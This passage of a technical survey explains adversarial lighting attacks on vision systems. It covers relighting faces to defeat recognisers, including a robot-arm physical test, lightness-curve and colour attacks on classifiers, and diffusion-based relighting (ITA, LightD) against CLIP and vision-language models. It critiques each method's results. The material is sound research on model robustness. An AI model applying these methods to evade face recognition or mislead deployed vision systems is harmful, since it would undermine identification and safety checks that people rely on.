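The reflectance cancels, so the attacker only has to estimate the shape of the face and the original light. Suppose even light gives every point a shading of 0.5, and the attacker raises c₂ from 0 to 0.3, which adds light from the right. The shading of skin that faces right rises to 0.8, so a pixel of 0.40 there becomes 0.40 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.64. The shading of skin that faces left falls to 0.2, so a pixel of 0.40 there becomes 0.16. Skin that faces the camera does not change.

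The formula bases shading only on which way the skin faces, so a nose cannot cast a new shadow across a cheek. Shadows and shiny spots in the original photograph also stay where they were, because the ratio can only brighten or darken them. For example, a gleam on the left of the forehead remains when the light moves from left to right. In deep shadow, the ratio also magnifies errors. Raising the shading from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the pixel by ten, along with any camera noise in it. These faults are hard to see when the lighting changes slightly but become more visible as the change grows.

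### Searching for the light

A face recogniser compares two photographs by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. Let φ stand for the recogniser's embedding, I for the clean photograph and L for its estimated lighting. The attack searches for new lighting L′:

minimise sim(φ(I relit with L′), φ(I)) over all L′ with ‖L′ − L‖∞ ≤ ε

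None of the nine lighting coefficients may change by more than ε, much as a norm-bounded attack limits changes to the pixels. The shading formula is smooth, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the similarity score with respect to each coefficient. The search takes ten steps, each moving every coefficient by ε/10 in the direction that lowers the similarity.

This search must be repeated for every photograph, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a network, ARNet, that produces the relit face in a single pass. One part estimates the original lighting, another converts it into adversarial lighting, and a third renders the face under the new lighting. The researchers first trained the estimating and rendering parts as an ordinary relighting system, using portraits with known lighting. They then froze those parts and trained the converter to lower the recogniser's similarity score while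 keeping the average pixel change small, which discourages strong light.

### Results against three face recognisers

Zhang and colleagues tested three face recognisers published by other teams between 2015 and 2019: FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace. They took 16 photographs of each person from two public collections, CelebA and VGGFace2, and relit eight. They then compared the relit photographs with the untouched photographs of the same person and of everyone else. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the recogniser gives a higher similarity to two photographs of one person than to photographs of two different people. A perfect recogniser has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

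The researchers optimised the light against FaceNet only, so the figures for ArcFace and CosFace measure transfer. These are the results on CelebA:

| Photographs | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Random light, ε = 0.8 | 0.951 | 0.877 | 0.884 |
| Optimised light, ε = 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.733 |
| One-pass network (version that adapts to each face) | 0.963 | 0.853 | 0.867 |

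Random light lowered FaceNet's AUC by about 0.05, and optimised light within the same limit lowered it by 0.27. At the smallest limit, 0.1, both kinds of light left the AUC above 0.99, so the rendering itself did little harm. Most of the damage to FaceNet therefore came from the choice of light. On the other two recognisers, random light caused about a third as much loss as optimised light, so an attacker who cannot compute gradients for any recogniser would gain something by trying unusual lighting.

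The optimised light transferred well, lowering AUC for ArcFace and CosFace by about four-fifths as much as for FaceNet. Although the one-pass network was trained against FaceNet, it lowered FaceNet's AUC by only 0.03 and ArcFace's by 0.09.

The attack needs large changes of light. With a limit of ε = 0.2, FaceNet's AUC was still 0.984, and with ε = 0.4 it was 0.895. Two software scores of image quality worsened at the larger limits. Maps of where the lighting had changed most showed that, at large limits, the light tended to come from below. Few everyday portraits are lit this way, so the lighting that works best against a recogniser may also look strange to people.

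Relighting made the recognisers much worse at separating people, as measured by AUC. However, a real system uses a fixed threshold, and two attacks with the same AUC can push very different numbers of faces below it. The AUC figures therefore do not give an attack success rate, such as how often a particular phone or door lock would have rejected its owner.

### Reproducing the light with a robot arm

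Zhang and colleagues also tried to create the computed light in a real room. They photographed a volunteer under natural light with a fixed camera and ran the digital attack on the picture. A robot arm then carried a bulb around the volunteer. At each step, the software estimated the current lighting from the camera image and drew it as shading on a ball. The brightest spot on the ball showed the bulb's direction, and the size of the area around it showed its distance. The arm moved until this ball matched the one for the adversarial light, and the camera then took a new photograph.

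The FaceNet similarity between the volunteer's reference picture and the original photograph was 0.71. Digital relighting reduced it to 0.31, while the real bulb reduced it to 0.59, a drop 30% as large. This may be partly because one bulb can only approximate lighting that nine coefficients describe. The test shows that real light can lower the score under close control, but it does not show that someone could walk past a camera unrecognised. It had only one volunteer, and whether 0.59 would defeat a given system depends on that system's threshold.

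The journal version, *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), kept the iterative search, the one-pass network and the robot arm. Later papers have applied the idea to new targets. *Lighting is Unreliable* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) relit videos of faces to disrupt software that measures heart rate from video. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* combines relighting with small pixel changes to stop face-swapping models from extracting a person's identity. This attack is meant as a protection, and it transfers without a stand-in copy of the face-swapping model.

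### A lightness curve for any photograph

ARA needs an estimate of the face's shape, so it would not work on a photograph of a palace or a bird without a comparable estimate. ALA does not use shape. Like the "curves" tool in a photo editor, it maps each brightness level to a new one. Sun, Juefei-Xu and colleagues described a first version in a workshop paper, *ALA*. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) developed the full method in a paper also titled *ALA*, which appeared at a multimedia conference in 2023.

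ALA first converts the picture to the Lab colour space, which separates lightness from colour. The L channel runs from black to white, a from green to red, and b from blue to yellow. ALA changes L and then recombines it with the original a and b. In real scenes, a change in light also affects a and b. Halving the light on a red apple, for example, lowers both by about a fifth as well as lowering L. ALA therefore makes darkened colours a little too vivid and brightened colours a little too pale.

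With L rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the curve consists of T straight pieces of equal width. Each piece has a weight θ, which sets its slope. For a pixel of lightness x that falls in piece t, the new lightness is

F(x) = (T / Σθ) × [θₜ(x − (t − 1)/T) + (θ₁ + … + θₜ₋₁)/T]

The first term in the brackets is the curve's rise within the piece, and the second is its height at the start of the piece. The factor T/Σθ scales the curve so that it ends at 1. If all the weights are equal, the image does not change.

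With T = 4 and weights (2, 1, 1, 0), the weights add up to 4, so the factor is 1 and each weight is the slope of its segment. The curve climbs from 0 to 0.5 over the darkest quarter of the range, then to 0.75, then to 1, and is flat over the brightest quarter. A pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.2, and one of 0.6 becomes 0.85. Every pixel from 0.75 to 1 becomes 1, so the brightest areas turn white, apart from a possible tint where colours are strong, and lose details such as the texture of clouds and the folds of a white shirt.

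The search is white-box and runs for 100 steps with 64 pieces. It continues even after the picture fools the model, because later steps produce pictures that transfer better.

### Letting dark areas become brighter than light ones

Photo editors keep every slope of the lightness curve positive, so that brighter areas stay brighter than darker ones. With this rule, called monotonicity, ALA succeeded about ten percentage points less often than other white-box unrestricted attacks, so Huang and colleagues dropped the rule. They argued that adding or removing a lamp can change which parts of a real scene are brighter, and that the viewer has no original for comparison.

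For example, with weights of (2, 2, −1, 1), a pixel of 0.5 becomes 1 and a pixel of 0.75 stays at 0.75, so a mid-grey area becomes brighter than a light grey one. The full attack starts from random weights between −0.2 and 0.8 instead of the unaltered picture, so about a fifth of the slopes are negative at the beginning.

These changes made the pictures look wrong, with overexposed and underexposed areas and large patches of nearly uniform brightness. Huang and colleagues added two constraints in response. The range constraint keeps every new lightness between the darkest and brightest values in the original, so a hazy scene that runs from 0.25 to 0.75 cannot acquire pure black or pure white. The distribution constraint is meant to stop weights from approaching zero, which is the flaw in the (2, 1, 1, 0) curve. It adds a reward for a large average size of the weights, ignoring their signs.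 (Read literally, the objective that Huang and colleagues print would reward flat pieces, but the algorithm in the workshop paper has the intended effect.)

The distribution constraint works less directly than its description suggests. The weights (2, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same average size and earn the same reward, although only the second set leaves the picture unchanged. The constraint helps because each search step raises all positive weights by the same amount, which has the largest relative effect on the small ones. If the last weight in the first set is just above zero and every weight rises by 1, the result is close to (3, 2, 2, 1). After scaling, the slopes are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, so the brightest quarter regains half its contrast. The reward also pushes negative weights further below zero, so it does not discourage reversals of light and dark.

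Huang and colleagues measured what each change did to the success rate on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and on VGG19, a different classifier that received the same pictures:

| Version of ALA | ResNet50 (white-box) | VGG19 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive slopes, no constraints | 84.3% | 24.4% |
| Positive slopes, both constraints | 74.0% | 13.5% |
| Negative slopes allowed | 94.2% | 29.6% |
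| Negative slopes and random start | 99.0% | 64.0% |
| Full attack, with both constraints | 97.5% | 44.1% |

The constraints made the full attack only slightly less effective against ResNet50 but reduced its transfer to VGG19 by almost a third. They also improved the image-quality scores. The constraints therefore hinder an attacker with access to the victim model less than one who relies on transfer.

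### ALA's success rates

On 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 kinds of object, the full attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on ResNet50, 96.2% on DenseNet121, 99.0% on VGG19 and 99.1% on MobileNet-v2. On 1,095 pictures from Places-365, a scene-recognition dataset, it succeeded 98.9% of the time on ResNet50, 96.4% on DenseNet161 and 99.0% on MobileNet-v2. Norm-bounded PGD with a limit of 2/255 succeeded 92.9% of the time on the ImageNet ResNet50 and 78.4% on the Places-365 ResNet50. ALA transferred less well to other models. Its ImageNet pictures for ResNet50 fooled DenseNet121 only 28.6% of the time, compared with 41.0% for ACE, an attack that applies a similar curve to colours.

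These were ordinary classifiers of the late 2010s without special defences, and several older attacks did about as well on them. The results show that adjusting a lightness curve is enough to fool such a model when the attacker has its gradients. They do not show that ALA was a strong attack for its time, and Huang and colleagues recommend it mainly for how its images look and how little computation it needs.

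Unusual brightness that is not found by a search does less harm if it is smooth. Jain, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, added fixed brightness patterns to small test pictures without using a model to choose them. One pattern darkened a corner by up to 140 of the 255 brightness levels and faded towards the opposite corner. It reduced the accuracy of the classifier VGG16 by 9% on the ten-class CIFAR10 collection and by 31% on a collection with 200 classes. A pattern of vertical stripes reduced accuracy on the same collections by 66% and 89%, but it looks much less like ordinary light. Training VGG16 on pictures with such patterns restored its accuracy on striped CIFAR10 images to about 95% of the original level.

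Huang and colleagues also tried to reproduce ALA with real lamps. They photographed each of 50 objects, ran a simpler 16-piece version of the attack, and arranged the lighting by hand until the scene resembled the adversarial picture. ResNet50 misclassified the new photographs of 80% of the objects. In the published example, it mistook a cup for a modem after the shadows of the cup and some bookshelves became darker. The experiment did not test other lighting changes for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the objects ResNet50 would have mislabelled under an arbitrary new arrangement of the lamps. A lightness curve also doesn't specify where light comes from, so the researchers had to decide where to put the lamps.

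### Attacks on colour, detail and exposure

ALA belongs to a family of attacks that each alter one familiar property of a photograph. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) introduced the earliest of these. The attack shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount around the colour wheel, shifts the saturation by another common amount, and tries up to 1,000 random combinations. This cut VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 93.6% to 5.7%, and a single random hue shift fooled the model on more than 14% of images. Later papers call the attack SemanticAdv, a name also used for an unrelated attack that alters facial features, such as how far a mouth is open.

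A uniform hue shift turns skin green and grass purple. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) avoided this by first dividing the picture into regions. It leaves people's colours unchanged and keeps vegetation, water and sky within ranges that viewers expect. Everything else, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour. The attack tries random colours with increasing strength and never changes the L channel.

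*Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced these hand-made rules with a library of real colour combinations, 20 for each of 150 kinds of region. The attack recolours the picture towards several combinations, keeps the result that most misleads a stand-in model, and refines it with gradients. Pictures optimised against ResNet-18 fooled VGG-19 72.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the hue shift and 27.8% for ColorFool. VGG-19 misclassified 11.4% of the clean images, so these rates include some errors that the attacks did not cause.

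Some attacks change brightness, as ALA does, but by different methods. *EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2019) trains a network to separate a picture into smooth areas and fine detail, then strengthens the detail in the L channel. It fooled ResNet-50 more than 99% of the time, and 52% of those pictures also fooled AlexNet, an older classifier. Jadena changes the exposure and adds noise to attack software that finds the object common to a group of pictures. AVA darkens a picture towards its corners, an effect called vignetting. Huang and colleagues object that vignetting is uncommon and may look suspicious. ACE, the colour attack that transfers better than ALA, uses what *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes as a piecewise-linear colour filter. It resembles ALA in form but changes colour instead of brightness.

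Yang and colleagues, who built the relighting attack LightD, later adapted six of these older attacks to image-captioning models. They measured the results with CIDEr, which scores how closely captions match ones written by people. On 1,000 MSCOCO photographs, ALA lowered the score least of the six attacks for all three models tested. The score fell by 23% on CLIPCap, 8% on BLIP and 11% on BLIP-2, compared with 58%, 38% and 37% under the hue shift. When BLIP answered questions about such photographs, its accuracy fell from 87% to 80% under ALA and to 61% under the hue shift.

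ALA's near-perfect success rate against classifiers therefore did not carry over to captioning. One likely reason is that many labels in a 1,000-label classifier are similar, so a small change to the image can make the classifier mistake one wading bird for another, while a caption such as "a bird standing in water" would still be correct. The colour attacks may also have an advantage because captions often mention colours, and a model that correctly describes a recoloured bus as purple would lose points.

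### Odd light and odd colour

Huang and colleagues chose lightness because they believe people tolerate strange light better than strange colour. They argue that photographs of the same scene often differ in lightness, whereas a purple river or a green sky contradicts common sense. On this view, an attacker can change lightness a great deal before anyone becomes suspicious.

Hosseini and Poovendran had also appealed to human vision, but for the opposite choice. They cited evidence that people name objects by shape more than by colour. Since the brightness of a picture carries most of the shape, they kept brightness fixed and changed the colours. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different conditions. A blue dog is still plainly a dog, so changing colour is safer for preserving content. It is also plainly odd, so changing lightness may be safer for avoiding suspicion. (The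 hue shift does not fully preserve brightness either. It keeps the largest of the red, green and blue values, and by that measure pure blue and pure yellow are equal, although yellow looks far lighter.)

Even as a claim about suspicion, the argument holds only for some objects. Shamsabadi and colleagues based ColorFool on research showing that people expect particular colours for skin, sky, plants and water. Viewers would be alarmed by a green sky but not by a red curtain recoloured green. In a photograph of a furnished room, an attacker might have more freedom with colour than with light, because recolouring a wall leaves the shadows consistent.

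Changing only the lightness of an image can also make it look wrong. EdgeFool leaves the a and b channels unchanged, but Huang and colleagues found that its images looked unnatural around the outlines of animals. They also describe images from their own attack, ALA, as suspicious when its two constraints are removed, which suggests that people do not readily accept all strange lighting.

The weakest step is the defence of reversed brightness. A lamp can make a dark wall brighter than a white one by lighting only the dark wall, but it cannot make black print brighter than the white paper around it, because both receive the same light. A lightness curve applies the same mapping at every position in the image, so if it reverses the order of two greys, it reverses them everywhere, including within an evenly lit surface. The result can resemble a partial photographic negative. ARA cannot produce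 this fault because its formula multiplies neighbouring points on a smooth surface by nearly the same ratio, which preserves the contrast between them.

Huang and colleagues support their claim with software measures. In one, on 100 pictures per attack, ALA's images had a statistical distance of 0.063 from clean photographs, the smallest among ALA and four other unrestricted attacks. EdgeFool was next at 0.075, then ColorFool at 0.11. Ratings from people would be a more direct test, and Fazlija and colleagues have collected them for the hue shift. To test the argument for ALA, the same raters would also have to judge lightness changes to the same scenes, with both attacks tuned to fool the model equally often. Otherwise, raters might prefer the lightness pictures only because ALA had made a weaker change.

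## Relighting with diffusion models

ARA cannot cast new shadows, and ALA does not represent where light comes from. A diffusion model can be used to attempt both because it regenerates the whole photograph. Two attacks from 2025, the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA) and LightD, search for lighting that causes a vision-language model to make errors. Both use a diffusion model called IC-Light to relight the image. IC-Light can produce backlighting, glows and the striped shadow of a window blind, but it can also change things other than the light, which makes it harder to attribute the vision-language model's errors to lighting.

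### How IC-Light relights a photograph

A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the random noise added to real images. To generate a new image, it starts from noise and removes a little of what it predicts at each step. IC-Light does this on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. An encoder turns the photograph into this smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels.

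Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2025), in *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing*, trained IC-Light on pairs of pictures that show the same subject under different light. The network receives the first picture, a noisy version of the second, and an environment map for the second. The environment map is an image of 32 by 32 pixels that records the colour and strength of the light from each direction. The network can predict the noise well only if it can infer how the subject looks in the new light.

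Few real photographs come in such pairs, so the developers made most of the pairs themselves. They selected 6 million pictures from a pool of 50 million, estimated the surface colours in each, and added artificial shading, shadows and highlights. They used the altered picture as the input and the original as the target. Another 4 million examples came from rendered 3D objects, and a smaller number came from light stages, rigs that photograph a subject under one lamp at a time.

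The released models accept simpler descriptions of the light. According to Zhang, Rao and Agrawala's *IC-Light GitHub Page* (2024), one version takes a text prompt, such as "sunshine from window", and another takes a background image and lights the subject to match it. With the text version, the user can also choose a side for the light, and choosing "left" starts the process from a latent that is white on the left and black on the right.

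### The rule that light adds up

A network trained only on such pairs may learn to change more than the light. The developers warn that it can become a random image generator that merely follows the outlines of the input. To prevent this, they used a fact about real scenes. If a photographer takes one picture with only the left lamp on and another with only the right lamp on, the sum of the two matches a picture with both lamps on:

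I(L₁ + L₂) = I(L₁) + I(L₂)

Here L₁ and L₂ are the two lightings, and I is the amount of light the camera records at each pixel. If a point on a wall sends the camera 0.2 units of light under the left lamp and 0.3 under the right, it sends 0.5 under both. The rule holds for amounts of light but not for the values in an ordinary image file. In the standard encoding for screens, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become about 124, 149 and 188 out of 255, but 124 plus 149 is 273, which is more than the maximum.

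During training, the program splits each environment map at random into two parts that add up to the whole. The network predicts the noise once for each part. A small second network, φ, learns how to combine the two predictions, since plain addition does not work for compressed images. The training then penalises the difference between the combined prediction and the noise that the program really added:

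penalty = ‖M ⊙ (ϵ − φ(ϵ₁, ϵ₂))‖²

In this formula, ϵ is the true noise, ϵ₁ and ϵ₂ are the two predictions, and M limits the comparison to the subject of the picture. The total loss is the ordinary prediction error plus 0.1 times this penalty.

Suppose the network painted a yellow hat black under light from the left but kept it yellow under light from the right. The two predictions would be hard to combine into the target picture, where the hat is yellow, so the penalty would be large. A network that painted the hat black under every light would satisfy the addition rule but still fail to match the target. The penalty applies only during training, so nothing enforces the rule when someone later relights a photograph.

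The constraint helped in a test on 50,000 rendered pictures for which the developers knew the correct result. The LPIPS distance from the correct picture was 0.10 with the constraint and 0.19 without it. Even with the constraint, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel error, was 23.7 decibels, or a typical error of about 17 of the 255 brightness steps. This error may be partly in the strength of the light and partly in the surfaces themselves. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala acknowledge that diffusion models tend to introduce randomness into what a picture shows.

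IC-Light does not always produce the lighting that a user requests either. *Neural Gaffer* (2024), which presents a rival method, rotated the light around an object and found that IC-Light moved the highlights inconsistently and barely changed some areas. *UniLumos* (2025), which presents another rival, used a vision-language model to score how well images matched the requested lighting, and specialised relighting models consistently scored poorly. An attack that finds a damaging set of lamp positions in IC-Light has therefore found a damaging instruction to the program, and real lamps in those positions could light the scene quite differently.

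### ITA's lamps and its objective

Liu and colleagues presented ITA at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025. The attack describes the light with three lamps, each of which has four numbers: a horizontal and a vertical position in the picture, an intensity *I*, and a radius *r*. At a distance of *d* pixels from a lamp's centre, its brightness is

F = I × exp(−d² / 2r²)

A lamp with an intensity of 0.8 and a radius of 40 pixels has a brightness of 0.8 at its centre, about 0.49 at a distance of 40 pixels and about 0.11 at 80 pixels. Where two lamps overlap, their brightnesses add. The attack can centre lamps anywhere in the picture, with intensities from 0.5 to 1 and radii from 10 to 50 pixels.

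The result is a map of soft-edged bright spots, which ITA gives to IC-Light as the light source. The lamps have no colour or depth, so the map cannot specify whether a lamp is in front of a sofa or behind it, and IC-Light has to fill this in. The formula also ignores which way a surface faces and what might block the light. Any physics in the pictures therefore comes mostly from IC-Light's training, although Liu and colleagues present the lamps as a model of physical lighting.

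Three terms make up the objective. The first is the adversarial loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The second is the LPIPS distance from the clean image, which discourages distortion. The third discourages the lamps from gathering in one place, by charging each pair of lamps for the amount by which their separation falls short of 50. With the weights that Liu and colleagues chose, the attack is meant to

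maximise L_adv − 0.1 × LPIPS − 0.01 × crowding

Two lamps with a separation of 20 have a shortfall of 30 and a penalty of 0.3. The minus signs here follow from each term's stated purpose. The published formula instead adds all three terms and maximises the total, which would reward distortion and crowding.

Liu and colleagues' formula for CLIP's probabilities omits a factor of about 100. If the experiments also omitted it, lowering the similarity to the correct label by 0.05 would raise the adversarial loss by at most 0.05, and an LPIPS increase of 0.5, weighted by 0.1, would cancel that gain. The LPIPS term would then seriously restrain the attack. If the experiments included the factor, the same drop in similarity could raise the loss by as much as 5, and the LPIPS term would hardly restrain the attack.

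### Searching without gradients

Liu and colleagues treat IC-Light as non-differentiable, so ITA does not compute how a small change to a lamp would change the loss. It instead uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which needs only a score for each attempt. LightD, however, does compute gradients through IC-Light.

CMA-ES maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over the twelve lamp numbers. In each round, it draws 20 lamp arrangements, IC-Light relights the photograph under each one, and the objective scores the results. The algorithm then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best arrangements and reshapes the distribution to match the combinations that scored well. For example, if the best arrangements pair a brighter left lamp with a lower right lamp, later draws tend to change both together. A squashing function keeps each number within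 its permitted range. The search ends after 200 rounds, or earlier if the scores stop improving.

A full search relights the photograph 4,000 times, which Liu and colleagues report takes about 40 minutes per photograph on one graphics card. The attack needs the victim model's probabilities but not its parameters or gradients, so it is black-box. An attacker could not run it directly against a service that returns only text.

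### CLIP's accuracy under random and optimised lamps

Liu and colleagues tested ITA on four versions of CLIP, using 300 photographs with clear subjects from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The photographs covered 30 categories, and the models had to choose among 80 labels. For comparison, the researchers had IC-Light relight the photographs under random lamps, without any search. The last column of the table divides the drop under random lamps by the drop under optimised ones.

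| Victim model | Clean | Random lamps | Optimised lamps | Share of the drop that random lamps cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 50% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 62% |

On three of the four models, placing the lamps at random had at least half the effect of the full search. EVA-CLIP, the largest model, was the most robust in both conditions.

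The comparison also favours the search, because random lighting seems to have had one try per photograph while CMA-ES had up to 4,000. Among the photographs that OpenCLIP first labelled correctly, roughly 27% failed under one random arrangement. If every new arrangement had the same independent chance of success, three tries would fool the model on 61% of them, but ITA reached only about 53%. The chances are clearly not independent. Some photographs must fail under many kinds of light, while others are still labelled correctly under nearly every arrangement tested in the search. It is therefore uncertain how much CMA-ES itself contributes. A fairer baseline would test 4,000 random arrangements on each photograph and keep the one that misleads the model most.

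Liu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded most often with two lamps, although their main tests used three. One possible reason is that no lamp's intensity can fall below 0.5, so the search cannot switch off a third lamp that does not help.

Random lamps also did more damage than two older lighting attacks that optimise a shadow or a patch of light, which left OpenCLIP at 84% and 94%. This may be because light across a whole scene is harder for the model than a local change, or because IC-Light repaints the photograph, which a drawn shadow does not. The comparison with the older attacks does not show which explanation is right. GPT-4o rated the pictures from all three attacks as less natural than the originals.

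### Captioning and question answering with ITA's pictures

Liu and colleagues then gave the relit photographs to six models that write captions and answer questions. They had optimised the light against the version of CLIP that corresponds to each model's image encoder, not against the model itself. This is an easy kind of transfer, because the attacker knows which encoder the victim model uses. GPT-4 scored the captions for consistency with the scene and the answers for correctness, both out of 100.

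| Victim model | Captions: clean | Random lamps | Optimised lamps | Answers: clean | Random lamps | Optimised lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 69.0 | 63.7 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 66.4 | 53.9 | 45 | 40 | 19 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-L encoder | 75.1 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 63 | 48 | 38 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-G encoder | 75.0 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 54 | 51 | 33 |
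| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 68 | 57 | 44 |

Optimised light lowered caption scores by 10 to 16 points and answer scores by 20 to 26. Random lamps account for 24% to 64% of the loss in captioning and 14% to 67% in question answering. For LLaVA-1.6 alone, the share is 28% in captioning and 67% in question answering.

Liu and colleagues' captioning results offer little support for their suggestion that larger models are somewhat more robust. LLaVA-1.5, which has 7 billion parameters and is one of the two largest models, lost 14.9 points, more than any other model except OpenFlamingo. The six models also differ in training data and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

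### How LightD builds its light

LightD, which Yang and colleagues published in May 2025, uses the version of IC-Light that takes a background image. When the researchers gave IC-Light text or a photographic background, it changed what the scene contained. They replaced the background with a plain colour gradient, so that IC-Light would have little to copy except light. The attack has five steps:

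1. GPT-4o receives the clean image and chooses a start colour, an end colour and a direction from fixed lists.
2. A program draws a lighting image that fades from the first colour to the second in that direction. A fade from orange (255, 160, 60) to dark blue (20, 30, 90), for instance, has a brown of about (138, 95, 75) halfway across.
3. IC-Light relights the photograph to match the lighting image.
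4. The attack adjusts the two colours, and a weight that sets how much of the image the start colour covers, to make the victim model err.
5. The attack adjusts the individual pixels of the lighting image.

Yang and colleagues say GPT-4o's role is to choose light that suits the scene, which would keep the result natural. But in the prompt in their appendix, they ask GPT-4o to consider how lighting could make objects hard to tell apart, permit dark colours "such as black", and request a combination that will "effectively obscure the details in the image". Such light may fool a model only by hiding the subject, and the picture would then fail the content-preserving rule.

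Steps 4 and 5 both use gradients of the objective J, which adds the victim model's loss to the CLIP similarity between the relit and clean images. The update in step 4 is

θ ← θ + α × sign(∇J)

where θ holds the two colours and the weight, seven numbers in all, and α is the step size. The direction stays as GPT-4o chose it. Step 5 makes the same kind of update to the lighting image, which has 786,432 adjustable numbers if it measures 512 by 512 pixels. In each round, the attack makes five resized copies of the lighting image, relights the photograph with every copy, and adds up the gradients. Changes that work only at one exact scale then have less influence.

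LightD is a white-box attack because it needs these gradients. Yang and colleagues give no numerical limit on how far the lighting image's pixels may move from their original values. The similarity term provides some restraint, but it can never exceed 1, while the victim model's loss can keep growing.

### LightD's results

Yang and colleagues compared LightD with the six older attacks they had adapted to captioning models, using 1,000 photographs from each of several collections. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of MSCOCO photographs; a lower score means a stronger attack.

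| Victim model | Clean | LightD | Strongest older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPCap | 1.094 | 0.211 | 0.200 (EdgeFool) |
| BLIP | 1.355 | 0.502 | 0.619 (EdgeFool) |
| BLIP-2 | 1.330 | 0.811 | 0.835 (hue shift) |

LightD reduced the score by 81% on CLIPCap, 63% on BLIP and 39% on BLIP-2. On Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, the reductions were 80%, 72% and 44%. BLIP-2, the newest of the three models, was the hardest to fool on both collections. LightD was clearly stronger than the older attacks on BLIP, but on BLIP-2 it barely improved on the hue shift from 2018. The case for LightD over the older attacks therefore depends heavily on how its pictures look, which Yang and colleagues judge using a software score called NIQE.

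In question answering, LightD reduced BLIP's accuracy on MSCOCO from 86.5% to 58.3% and BLIP-2's from 56.8% to 40.3%. EdgeFool, which sharpens fine detail, reduced BLIP's accuracy almost as much, to 58.5%. On DAQUAR, a harder collection of questions, LightD reduced BLIP's accuracy from 24.2% to 11.7% and BLIP-2's from 15.9% to 8.5%. Yang and colleagues write that LightD was the strongest attack on both models and both collections, but in their own figures the hue shift reduced BLIP-2's accuracy on DAQUAR further, to 6.9%.

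### Whether free pixel changes count as relighting

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of LightD to measure what each contributed. They did this for BLIP-2's captions on MSCOCO.

| Version of LightD | CIDEr | Share of the full attack's drop |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.330 | – |
| Colours and weight only | 1.136 | 37% |
| Lighting image's pixels only | 0.868 | 89% |
| Both | 0.811 | 100% |
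| Both, from random starting colours | 0.829 | 97% |
| Both, with one copy of the lighting image instead of five | 0.954 | 72% |

GPT-4o's advice added little to the attack's strength, since random starting colours did nearly as well. Using several resized copies, a technique from an earlier attack that changes the photograph's own pixels, mattered much more. Most of the attack's effect came from adjusting the lighting image's pixels. This step resembles an ordinary pixel attack, except that the changes reach the final picture through IC-Light.

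Whether the result is still relighting depends on what IC-Light does with the adjusted pixels. An elaborate lighting image can be physically possible, since a wall of coloured screens around a scene could produce very complicated light. But nine coefficients, as in ARA, are usually enough to describe the lighting on a matte surface, or 27 for coloured light. If IC-Light rendered light accurately, most of the fine pattern in such an image would have little effect on matte objects.

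The large gain from free pixels has at least two possible explanations. The pixel search may have found broad patterns of light that a fade between two colours cannot express, such as a red patch on one side and two blue ones on the other, which would still be relighting in the ordinary sense. Alternatively, the fine pattern may have made IC-Light change textures, edges or objects. This is plausible because IC-Light joins the background image to the photograph at the network's input, with their regions aligned, so a pattern in the background image could leave a mark at the same place in the photograph.

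Blurring the optimised lighting image and relighting the photograph again would help to separate these explanations. If BLIP-2's captions stayed poor, broad changes of light would be enough to explain the damage. If they recovered, the attack would depend on fine detail that has little to do with light. Yang and colleagues do not report this test. Without it, only the version that adjusts colours and weight is relighting by design, and that version caused 37% of the drop. The full attack is better described as an attack on the instructions to a relighting program.

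*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* separates relighting from pixel noise more clearly than LightD does. It relights a portrait by changing lighting coefficients, then adds pixel noise under a separate, small limit. Two of the nine coefficients stay fixed to avoid poor illumination, and a penalty applies if any of the other seven leaves the range typical of the attack's training portraits. Researchers can switch off either the relighting or the noise and measure the effect of the other. They can't do the same with LightD, because its pixel changes act through the lighting image.

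### Separating the light from the repainting

ITA and LightD pass every relit image through IC-Light's encoder, noise-removal steps and decoder, but not the clean images. A model might therefore err because of the new light or because IC-Light has softened a texture, moved an edge or redrawn a small object. Neither study includes the simplest control, which would be to have IC-Light reproduce each photograph under its original light and then test the victim model on the copy.

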